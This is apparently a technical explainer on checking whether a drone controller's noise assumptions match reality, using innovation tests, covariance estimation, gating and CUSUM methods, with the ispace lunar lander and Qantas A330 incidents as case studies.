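The mean test averages N innovations. If the model is right, the average ē has a variance of (P + R)/N, so the quantity

N ē² / (P + R)

exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Suppose a steady wind shifts the drone by 1 cm per cycle. With K = 0.5, the drone settles 2 cm off target on average, and so do its readings. About 11 readings then give a 90% chance of detecting the wind.

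Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*, apply this test over a sliding window to detect anchors and other objects pressing on a cable. If the disturbances are correlated in time or not Gaussian, the theoretical alarm threshold does not give the intended rate of false alarms, so they advise setting the threshold from recorded data.

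The normalised innovation squared (NIS) test checks the size of the innovations by dividing each squared innovation by P + R. When the model is right, the sum of N NIS values from one sensor has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of N independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1. Dividing the limits of the central 95% of this distribution by N gives the range in which the average NIS should fall in 95% of windows of N values.

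| Readings in the window | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 240 | 0.83 | 1.19 |

*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) calls a filter "optimistic" if its average is above the upper limit and "pessimistic" if it is below the lower one. A filter that discards readings with large innovations should still log those readings, because the remaining innovations vary too little. The title of *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) names this effect.

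The autocorrelation test checks whether the innovations are white. It divides their lag-1 autocovariance, C1, by their variance, C0, to give the lag-1 correlation. If the innovations are white, the measured correlation lies within ±1.96/√N in about 95% of windows of N readings. For 100 readings, the limits are about ±0.2. Engineers can apply the same limits to longer lags.

A related quantity, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), is the squared error of the estimate divided by the variance the filter computes for that error. It requires the true state, so engineers can calculate it only in simulation or with a more accurate reference such as motion capture. Chen and colleagues note that the NIS needs only sensor logs. The two can differ greatly. With a constant 3 cm bias, the drone's readings still average zero and the mean NIS is 1, but the mean NEES is 10.

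### Signatures of a noisy sensor and of rough air

The table shows the long-run results for the drone. Every filter assumes Q = 1.

| R assumed | Real R | Real Q | Mean NIS | Lag-1 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 7 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 19 | 7 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.38 |

When training understated the sensor noise, V is 8 and the innovations have a variance of 8 + 20 = 28. The filter predicts a variance of 4, so the mean NIS is 28 / 4 = 7. The correlation is negative because the gain is too high. A reading that is too high makes the controller push the drone down too far, so the next reading tends to be low.

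When training overstates the noise, the innovations have a variance of 5 instead of the predicted 25. The gain is too low, so each correction leaves too much of the deviation and the next innovation tends to have the same sign.

Rough air with a good sensor also gives a mean NIS of 7, but with a correlation of +0.43, because the gain is too low for the gusts. The sign of the correlation therefore distinguishes a noisier sensor from a more disturbed system.

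The two problems need opposite corrections. One older approach, covariance matching, compares the innovations' measured covariance with the predicted one. Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues (*On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, 2020) describe a version that raises Q whenever the measured covariance is much larger than predicted, and note that nobody has proved it converges. For the drone with the noisier sensor, raising the assumed Q from 1 to 19 would increase the gain from 0.5 to 0.91 and the variance of x from 8 to about 18. The mean NIS would still be 1.7, so the method would raise Q again. Correcting R instead would lower the variance of x to 5.

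The last two rows show why engineers need both tests. If R and Q are both ten times larger than assumed, the gain is right and the innovations are white, so only the NIS test detects that the filter's uncertainty estimate is wrong. In the final row, the mean NIS is 1 even though the gain is wrong. This happens because the innovation variance with K = 0.5 is (R + Q)/0.75, so any R and Q that sum to 3 give a mean NIS of 1.

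Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, found a similar case with two sensor channels. They simulated an object moving in a plane, with measurement noise values of 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. A filter that assumed 0.122 and 0.294, along with the wrong disturbances, still had a mean NIS of 2, the correct value for two channels. It predicted too little error in one direction and too much in the other, and these mistakes cancelled out in the mean. They still affected the variance of the NIS, so Chen and colleagues propose checking that as well. This check would not help with a single sensor, as on the drone, because each innovation on its own has exactly the predicted distribution, but the correlation between innovations would still reveal the problem.

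### Recovering R and Q from a log

The same two statistics also provide estimates of the real noise variances. The innovations' variance is C0 = V + R, and the expression for C1 rearranges to C1 = V − K C0. An engineer who knows the gain can therefore calculate

V = C1 + K C0

R = C0 − V

Q = K²C0 + 2K C1

If the controller has a gain of 0.5 and the logged measurements have C0 = 28 and C1 = −6, then V = −6 + 14 = 8, R = 20 and Q = 7 − 6 = 1. If C1 is +12 instead, the same formulas give R = 2 and Q = 19.

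This is the scalar form of a method that Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, derived for systems with any number of states and sensors. He tested whether the innovations were correlated and, if they were, used their covariances to estimate Q and R. The engineer must know the form of Q, and Q must have fewer unknown elements than the number of states times the number of sensors. When these conditions fail, Mehra instead finds the best gain without identifying Q.

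The estimate of Q can be imprecise because the sensor's noise hides most of the information about the gusts. For the drone with R = 20, a log of 1,000 readings gives R with a standard error of about 1.3, but Q, whose real value is 1, has a standard error of about 0.8. Roughly one log in ten would give a negative Q, which is impossible for a variance. Running the filter again over the same log with a gain close to the correct 0.2 lowers the standard error of Q to about 0.3. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mehra also suggested repeating the estimation with the improved gain.

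### Later corrections and automatic tuning

Odelson, Rajamani and Rawlings (2003), in *A New Autocovariance Least-Squares Method for Estimating Noise Covariances*, criticised Mehra's method for first estimating the prediction error covariance, then subtracting to find R, and finally solving for Q, which carries errors from each step into the next. Their method instead fits Q and R together to the innovations' covariances at many lags. An engineer can start from any gain that keeps the filter stable, and can require both estimates to be non-negative.

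The comparison used 200 simulated logs of 1,000 readings each, with a true Q of 0.5. Mehra's estimates were so scattered that the plot of Q runs from −30 to 30. The one-step method's estimates fit on a plot from 0.1 to 0.9, and none was negative even without the constraint.

Odelson and colleagues also showed that Mehra's conditions for a unique answer were wrong. In one system with three states and two sensors, the conditions hold, but many values of Q fit the data equally well. In another, the sensor gives no information about one of the two states, so the conditions fail, yet Q and R are still unique. *Unobservable Systems* (2025) likewise concludes that unobservable states don't always prevent engineers from identifying the noise.

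Zhang and colleagues derived a corrected condition. Under their assumptions, R can always be estimated, and any ambiguity lies in Q. In Odelson and colleagues' three-state example, the ambiguity disappears if the disturbances to the three states are independent. Zhang and colleagues' result is reassuring for an engineer who suspects the sensor, but it assumes white noise, a correct model of the motion and enough data.

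Estimating noise from innovations can require a lot of data. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a five-state system, Mehra's method and a 1974 method by Pierre Bélanger needed about 4,500 readings to reliably produce stable gains. Zhang and colleagues' own method always produced a stable gain, but even with 10,000 readings, its typical error for one sensor's noise variance was 0.55 when the true value was 1. That sensor's innovations had a variance of 65, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the state. For a second sensor with the same noise but an innovation variance of 2.45, the typical error was 0.05.

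According to *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022), autocovariance least squares cannot determine the noise covariances uniquely if the system's inputs are unknown. Developers should therefore log the controller's actions along with the sensor readings.

More recent algorithms aim to run faster and track changes in the noise. *Noise Covariance Estimation in Adaptive Kalman Filtering* describes methods that update the estimates from small batches of data and run about ten times faster than processing the whole log at once, with similar or better accuracy. The algorithm in *A Single-Pass Noise Covariance Estimation Algorithm in Nonswitching Multiple-Model Adaptive Kalman Filters* (Kim, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) reads each measurement only once and handles covariances that occasionally jump by an unknown amount.

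Other methods search for settings that make the innovations look right. Mohan and colleagues run the filter over the same data repeatedly until its statistics settle. Chen and colleagues' 2018 and 2023 papers use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of previous trials and uses it to choose the next Q and R to try. One common score for each trial is

| ln(average NIS / number of sensor channels) |

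which is zero when the average is correct. This score can't distinguish the drone's many combinations with R + Q = 3. The 2023 paper therefore adds the variance of the NIS and evaluates the filter over several prediction intervals. Running the filter with longer gaps between readings helps because disturbances accumulate during a gap, while the noise in a single reading stays the same.

### How many readings a test needs

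The number of readings needed depends on how far the mean NIS moves from 1. Let r be its new value. The average of N values has a standard deviation of about √(2/N) if the model is right and r√(2/N) after the change. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the change, an increase requires about

N = 2 [(1.96 + 1.28r) / (r − 1)]²

For a drone whose controller assumes R = 2, this gives the following numbers.

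| Real R | Mean NIS | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.17 | 860 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 240 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 75 |
| 20 | 7 | 7 |

At ten readings a second, the test needs 24 seconds to detect a rise from 2 to 3. The delay has little effect on average performance, because the variance of x rises only from 2 to 2.33 and the best controller for that sensor would achieve 2.30. The effect on safety is larger, with the chance of being beyond the 6 cm limit in a given cycle rising from 0.002% to about 0.009%. A developer with a very strict limit may therefore care about changes that take minutes to detect.

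Finding the cause takes longer than detecting a large change. With R at 20, seven readings are enough for an NIS alarm, but it takes about 230 to distinguish the correlation of −0.21 from zero. An engineer who only has to choose between a noisy sensor (−0.21) and rough air (+0.43) needs about 30 readings for a 5% chance of error.

### Changes that begin at an unknown moment

The calculation above assumes that every reading in the window was taken after the change. If a sensor starts to fail partway through a window, the good readings from before the failure dilute the average. A short window avoids this but misses small changes.

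The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, needs no fixed window. It keeps a running score g, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + ℓ(t))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the new innovation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it has not. For Gaussian innovations whose variance rises by a factor r, it is

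ℓ = ½ [(1 − 1/r) × NIS − ln r]

To watch for a rise in R from 2 to 3, the engineer sets r = 1.33. Apart from a constant factor, the test then adds NIS − 1.15 to the score at each reading. While the sensor works as assumed, the average step is −0.15, so the score keeps returning to zero, which erases old evidence. After R rises, the average step is +0.18 and the score climbs.

If the test raises an alarm when the sum of these steps passes about 35, standard approximations give one false alarm in about 4,800 readings and an average delay of about 160 readings after the change. Testing successive windows of 240 readings at the 5% level gives the same rate of false alarms but usually takes longer to detect the change. This CUSUM detects only increases, so an engineer who also wants to detect overstated noise has to run a second sum with r below 1.

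The engineer must choose r before knowing the size of the change, but the test also works if the change is larger than expected. If R jumps to 20, the average step is almost 6, and the sum passes 35 in six or seven readings.

### Policies that have no filter

A policy that acts on raw readings does not compute predictions, so developers have to obtain innovations another way. In the drone example, the readings can serve as innovations because the controller's gain is exactly right for its training noise. Readings can rarely be used this way when the controller is a neural network.

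Developers can fit a separate predictor that estimates the next reading from recent readings and actions. They run it alongside the policy without letting it affect the controls, and treat its errors as innovations. The predictor's errors on held-out data provide the expected variance and correlation, in place of the values a Kalman filter would calculate.

If developers fit the predictor to simulated flights, its errors on the real drone will reflect any difference from the simulator, including differences in the dynamics. Fitting it to the first real flights instead makes the existing mismatch part of the baseline, so the test can detect only later changes.

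The data must also contain some variation in the policy's actions that isn't determined by the readings. If every action equals −0.5 times the reading, the predictor can't separate the action's effect from that of the preceding reading. Its predictions may be accurate for this policy but wrong for an updated one. Adding small random variations to the actions solves this problem.

Bahnam and colleagues used a prediction in this way in 2025, when they added an accelerometer check to their racing drone, although their system also has a filter. The check compares each acceleration reading with a value calculated from the motor speeds and the drone's motion, and rejects the reading if they differ by more than a fixed limit. A limit on single readings catches large errors immediately but misses most moderate ones. On the example drone, a limit of five predicted standard deviations is 10 cm. About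 6% of readings would exceed it with R at 20, but only about one in 70,000 with R at 3.

A simpler method uses the differences between consecutive readings. If the sensor samples fast enough, the drone hardly moves between readings, so nearly all the difference comes from sensor noise. Each difference contains two independent errors, so half the average squared difference is close to R. This is the Allan variance for blocks of one reading, calculated in flight instead of on the bench.

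When the drone is moving, the accuracy of the estimate of R depends heavily on the sampling rate. If the drone climbs at 2 metres per second and the range finder takes 1,000 readings a second, the drone moves 0.2 cm between readings, which adds only 0.02 cm² to the estimate. At ten readings a second, it moves 20 cm and adds 200 cm², far more than a typical R of 16 cm². Engineers can remove the effect of a steady climb by taking the differences between successive differences. For white noise, the average square of these second differences is 6R. Like the bench test, neither version measures a constant bias, and both underestimate errors that persist from one reading to the next. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the first method's estimate is only a tenth of their variance.

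### Comparing deployed and training observations

Developers can also compare the readings from deployment with those from training, which requires no predictor or model of the motion. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the proportion of readings below each value in the two sets and takes the largest gap. On the drone trained for R = 2, the readings have a variance of 4 in training and 28 with the noisier sensor. The largest gap is 0.22, which 100 deployed readings would usually be enough to detect if the training set is large. The NIS test needs about seven readings because it checks specifically for a change in variance.

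The greater difficulty is interpreting the result. The distribution of readings depends on the sensor and on the states that the drone visits:

p(y) = Σ p(y | x) p(x), summed over all states x

A sensor mismatch changes p(y | x), the distribution of readings y in a given state x, but a two-sample test compares p(y), which also changes with p(x). If a drone trained to hover at 2 metres is told to hover at 3, almost every reading will differ from the training data even though the sensor is perfect. Rough air, a new payload or an updated policy also changes which states the drone visits. So does a noisy sensor, because the policy reacts to its errors.

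For the drone, the noisier sensor (R = 20, Q = 1) and the rougher air (R = 2, Q = 19) produce the same distribution of single readings, a Gaussian with a variance of 28. No test on single readings can tell them apart, however much data it uses. Such a test also can't detect a mismatch when R + Q = 3, because the readings then have the same variance as in training.

Developers can reduce the confusion by comparing flights with the same target and similar weather, or by comparing pairs of consecutive readings instead of single ones. Pairs capture the lag-1 correlation, which differs between the noisy sensor and the rough air. Comparing each reading with a prediction from earlier readings and actions reduces the confusion further, because the prediction accounts for where the drone already was. Standard two-sample tests assume independent data, but consecutive readings from one flight often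 resemble each other. Treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence and causes false alarms, so developers should set the alarm threshold by comparing whole flights known to be normal.

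## How far can an alarm, or its absence, be trusted?

Every test on innovations compares a reading with a prediction based on earlier readings from the same sensor. An error present in both cancels out, so the tests may not raise an alarm even when the drone is flying at the wrong height. They can also raise an alarm when the sensor is working perfectly.

### What feedback hides

In the one-dimensional example, the drone's true deviation is the reading minus the sensor's error, x = y − v. Substituting this into the equation of motion, with u = −K y, gives

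y(t+1) = (1 − K) y(t) + w(t) + v(t+1) − v(t)

The sensor's error is detectable in the readings only if it changes from one reading to the next, so no test on this sensor alone can reveal a constant bias, however long the log.

A bias that appears suddenly is visible only briefly. A jump of 3 cm shifts the average reading by 3 cm at first, then by 1.5 cm and 0.75 cm in the next two cycles, as the controller moves the drone to the wrong height. With K = 0.5 and R = 2, the innovations have a standard deviation of 2 cm, so a mean test on the ten readings after the jump would detect it about 16% of the time. Slow drift is harder to find. A bias that grows steadily to 3 cm over 300 cycles shifts the average reading by 0.02 cm during that time, much less than the standard deviation of the average of 300 readings, which is about 0.12 cm.

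The bias disappears completely from the average reading because the drone moves in the same way at every height. If a weak spring removed 10% of the drone's deviation each cycle, the controller would have to keep pushing against it to hold the wrong height, and the average reading would settle at about a sixth of the bias.

### Correlated noise that looks like a better sensor

Now suppose the sensor's errors have the assumed variance of 2 but a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next. The change between neighbouring errors has a variance of 2R(1 − ρ) = 0.4, compared with 4 for white noise, so the readings scatter less than the filter predicts. With the values of V and C found earlier for this sensor, their variance is

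C0 = V + R + 2C = 3.09 + 2 − 3.27 = 1.82

The filter predicts 4, so the mean NIS is 0.45. Multiplying the equation for y(t+1) by y(t) and averaging gives the covariance between neighbouring readings:

C1 = (1 − K) C0 − (1 − ρ)(R + C) = 0.91 − 0.04 = 0.87

The lag-1 correlation is therefore 0.87/1.82, or +0.48. The variance of the drone's deviation has risen from 2 to 3.1, but an engineer would conclude that the sensor is better than assumed, because a low NIS with a positive correlation is what overstated noise produces. Checking longer lags barely helps, since the correlation between readings two steps apart is 0.22, and white sensor noise that produced the same lag-1 correlation would give 0.24.

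### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the drone carries a second height sensor of a different type, with white noise of variance 2, which the controller does not use. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true height:

y₁ − y₂ = v₁ − v₂

The difference does not depend on the gusts, the controller or the model of the motion.

| Error of the first sensor | Mean innovation | Mean NIS | Lag-1 correlation | Mean difference between sensors | Lag-1 correlation of the difference |
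|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, R = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, R = 2, plus a constant 3 cm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 cm | 0 |
| Correlation 0.9, R = 2 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.48 | 0 | +0.45 |

About five pairs of readings give a 90% chance of detecting the 3 cm bias, and about 50 pairs are enough to detect the correlation. The comparison does not show which of the two sensors is wrong, and it cannot detect an error that both share.

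### Gating

Many filters discard a reading if its innovation exceeds a limit, or gate. A 95% gate on one sensor accepts innovations within 1.96 predicted standard deviations. If the engineer calculates the NIS from accepted readings only, the largest values are missing from the average. In *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, Barak Or derives the size of this effect. For a single channel and a gate at g standard deviations, his result reduces to

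mean NIS = 1 − 2gφ(g) / (share of readings accepted)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At g = 1.96 this comes to 0.76. Over 240 readings the lower limit of the usual test is 0.83, so a filter with a perfect model would appear overcautious.

A poor filter can appear sound for the same reason. If the innovations' real variance is about 2.1 times the predicted one, the accepted readings have a mean NIS of 1. For the drone, ignoring the gate's own effect on control, this corresponds to a real R of about 5.4 instead of 2. The share of rejected readings is more informative in this case, because it rises from 5% to about 18%. The mean NIS of a single channel's accepted readings cannot exceed 1.28, however noisy the sensor becomes, as long as the innovations are Gaussian with mean zero.

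The autocorrelation test may not help either, because the gain stays correct if R and Q are wrong by the same factor. If the real R and Q were both about 2.1 times the assumed ones, the drone's innovations would average zero and be nearly white, and the accepted innovations would have a mean NIS close to 1. The filter would nearly pass all three tests even though its computed error variance was less than half the real one.

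Gating also biases filters that tune themselves. In simulations by Or, a filter with a correct model tracked an object moving in a plane over 1,200 runs of 120 steps. When the filter adjusted R until the NIS of its accepted readings matched the textbook value, R ended at 0.80 times its true value. The smaller R narrowed the gate, and the share of readings the filter used fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. Correcting the target NIS for gating brought R to 1.04 times its true value. The mean NEES, which compares the error in the estimated state with the filter's own uncertainty, was still 4.4 when it should have been 4, so a correct NIS did not guarantee that the filter's uncertainty was correct.

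### A lander that rejected correct readings

On 26 April 2023, the first lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace was descending towards a site inside a crater. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander crossed the rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The software was designed to reject altitude readings far from its own estimate, so it treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, and then probably fell.

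SpaceNews reported that the range finder had been working correctly. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rule was chosen deliberately "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The large innovation was real, but it came from the terrain rather than a sensor fault. ispace had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

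A gate therefore needs a way to readmit a sensor. Suppose the example drone has a 95% gate and flies off the edge of a table 75 cm high, so every reading is then 75 cm larger than predicted. A Kalman filter that rejects a reading still adds Q to its prediction variance, which slowly widens the gate. In still air, the gate would take about 1,460 rejected readings to widen enough to accept the new ones, or nearly two and a half minutes at ten readings a second. A long run of rejected readings that agree with one another should count as evidence against the prediction as well as against the sensor.

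### Spikes that passed a consistency check

The opposite failure occurred on 7 October 2008, on a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how one of three units that process air data began to output brief, false values. Some of these were readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

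The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the median of all three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and if the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. The ATSB's full report explains that these checks handled a sudden lasting change, a steadily growing error or a single spike. But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next sample without comparing the three sensors. A spike shorter than one second started the hold, and a second spike was present when it ended. In the manufacturer's reconstruction of the first dive, the computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a correct 2.3 degrees and acted on 26 degrees.

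The manufacturer had required the aircraft to behave acceptably if one sensor's value ran away. It also knew that spikes occurred, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the flaw had caused a dive. That flying had tested the rule almost entirely on other patterns.

The lander and the aircraft both used controllers designed by engineers, not trained policies. But both cases concern the rules that decide which readings a controller receives, and a trained policy may depend on similar rules. An attacker may also be able to evade tests of this kind.

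### False alarms over long operation

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so frequent testing produces many false alarms. A drone that takes ten readings a second and tests successive windows of 240 readings runs 150 tests an hour and raises, on average, 7.5 false alarms. If its sensor degrades once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 7,500 marks a real change, and the crew will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

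If the developers instead accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours, each window needs roughly 700 readings, or 70 seconds instead of 24, to keep a 90% chance of detecting a rise in R from 2 to 3. This is a modest increase for a reduction in false alarms by a factor of several thousand, and about half of the alarms would now be real. A fleet of 100 such drones in continuous use would still produce a false alarm every ten hours.

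These figures assume that the model is otherwise exact, which no real model is. If the real R is 2.2 instead of 2, the mean NIS is 1.07. This mismatch has a negligible effect on control, but a test on about 5,000 readings, or eight minutes of flight, has a 90% chance of detecting it. A long enough log will therefore trigger an alarm for almost any drone. Developers can avoid this by deciding how large a mismatch matters, then setting the threshold to detect one that large.

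### Estimating R again

After an NIS alarm, an engineer might estimate R from the flight log. For the sensor with correlated noise, the formulas based on C0 and C1 give R = 0.04 and Q = 1.33, although the true values are 2 and 1. With the resulting gain of 0.97, the variance of x falls slightly, from 3.1 to 3.0, so the drone's control happens not to suffer. But the filter now computes a standard deviation of 0.19 cm for its estimation error, when the true value is 1.4 cm. A safety margin of three computed standard deviations would shrink to 0.6 cm, less than half of one true standard deviation.

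The estimates can be unreliable even when the noise is white. Mohan and colleagues warn that estimating R and Q together from unsuitable statistics tends to overstate one and understate the other, because the two have opposite effects on the filter. When unrecorded forces act on the drone, such as a person pushing it, a unique answer is possible only under restrictive conditions, according to *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022). In one simulated example with R already known, estimates of Q from 500 logs of 1,000 readings scattered around the true value. These problems are a reason to remove the sensor, if possible, and measure R on the bench again before changing the filter.

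### Widening the margin

Widening the safety margin is often the best immediate response to a high NIS, because it does not require diagnosing the cause. However, the wider margin restricts the drone's movement somewhat, and in a narrow space it may leave the drone with no permitted action.

Letting a system both widen and narrow its margin automatically is dangerous. Suppose the drone sets its margin at three computed standard deviations, or 3 cm, and multiplies it by the square root of the mean NIS. With correlated noise, the margin shrinks to 2 cm, but three real standard deviations would be 4.3 cm. Developers can let the system widen its margin automatically but require independent evidence, such as a comparison with a second sensor, before it narrows the margin.

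### Switching to another sensor or controller

If the drone has a spare sensor, it can stop using the suspect one, but it may reject the correct one by mistake. The A330's rule for holding the last value was a response to such an error. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, the two angle-of-attack sensors on one side were temporarily wrong in the same way, and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. The manufacturer then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold, which led to the accident 17 years later.

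Switching to another controller that receives the same false readings does not help. After the first dive in 2008, the A330's self-monitoring detected a discrepancy in the main computer and transferred control to a second computer, then to a third. All three used the same air data and rule, and less than three minutes after the first dive, the third computer commanded a second dive. During that dive, further faults put the aircraft into a simpler control mode that lacked one of the two functions pushing the nose down, and the dive was less severe. A backup controller is therefore more useful if it relies less on the suspect sensor, even if it performs worse in normal flight.

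### Retraining

Retraining takes longest, and its results depend on how accurate the diagnosis is. If developers put the false estimates R = 0.04 and Q = 1.33 into the simulator, the predicted variance of the drone's deviation will be 1.4, but the real variance will be 3.0. If the fault is a constant bias, no choice of R will correct it.

Developers also have to test the new policy in closed loop. Replaying recorded readings through it shows which actions it would choose, but not where those actions would have taken the drone. A policy that behaves differently will produce different readings, so alarm thresholds based on the old policy's flights may no longer apply.

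### Policies that repair themselves

A policy could instead keep learning during operation, but a deployed robot has no access to the true state and usually has no reward signal or expert to correct it. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) use agreement within a group of policies as a substitute.

The controller is an ensemble of recurrent networks. In training, each network receives a different random subset of the sensor readings and learns to imitate an expert policy. In operation, each network outputs an action and a variance, and the controller combines the actions, giving more weight to those with low variance. After every step, the algorithm adjusts each network to make the combined action more probable, with larger adjustments for networks that contributed less. If one sensor fails, the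 networks that never used it still output sensible actions, and the others gradually learn to copy them. The controller computes an approximate gradient for these updates as it runs, so it does not have to stop and replay recorded data.

Lemmel and colleagues tested three faults in simulation.

- They added a constant 0.1 to one joint-angle reading of a four-legged robot, which left it unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of adaptation, ensembles whose networks received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered close to their original performance. An ensemble whose networks received every reading did not recover, and neither did any ensemble without adaptation.
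- They set another joint reading to zero. Adaptation restored part of the lost performance.
- They gradually increased the noise on two readings of a two-legged runner, up to a standard deviation of 0.1. With adaptation it ran further before it collapsed.

The first result is relevant to the drone because the fault was a constant bias, which the drone cannot detect with its single range finder. The four-legged robot, however, has many sensors with overlapping information. In an ensemble of policies for the drone, every member would rely on the same range finder, so there would be no unaffected member to copy.

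Whether at least one network does not use the faulty reading also depends partly on chance. If each of five networks has a 50% chance of receiving a given reading, the probability that all five use the faulty one is about 3%. If each has a 70% chance, the probability is 17%. If two sensors fail at once and each network receives half the readings, all five use at least one faulty reading about 24% of the time. Lemmel and colleagues did not test mixed faults in several sensors, faults that depend on the robot's actions, or a physical robot.

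The method also relies on affected networks outputting a high variance, which nothing guarantees. If their variance stays low, the ensemble can train its healthy members to copy the wrong action. Each network's influence also depends on the order in which the networks are combined. Under the paper's formula, if five networks have equal variance, the last one supplies half of the combined action and the first two only a sixteenth each. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and leave the choice of order to future work.

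Recovery was not immediate in the first test. Unlike a simulated robot, which can start a new episode if it cannot walk, a drone that loses control may not get a second attempt. Developers who use this kind of adaptation would still need a safety filter with its own sensor, and a stored copy of the original policy to restore if the updates make performance worse.
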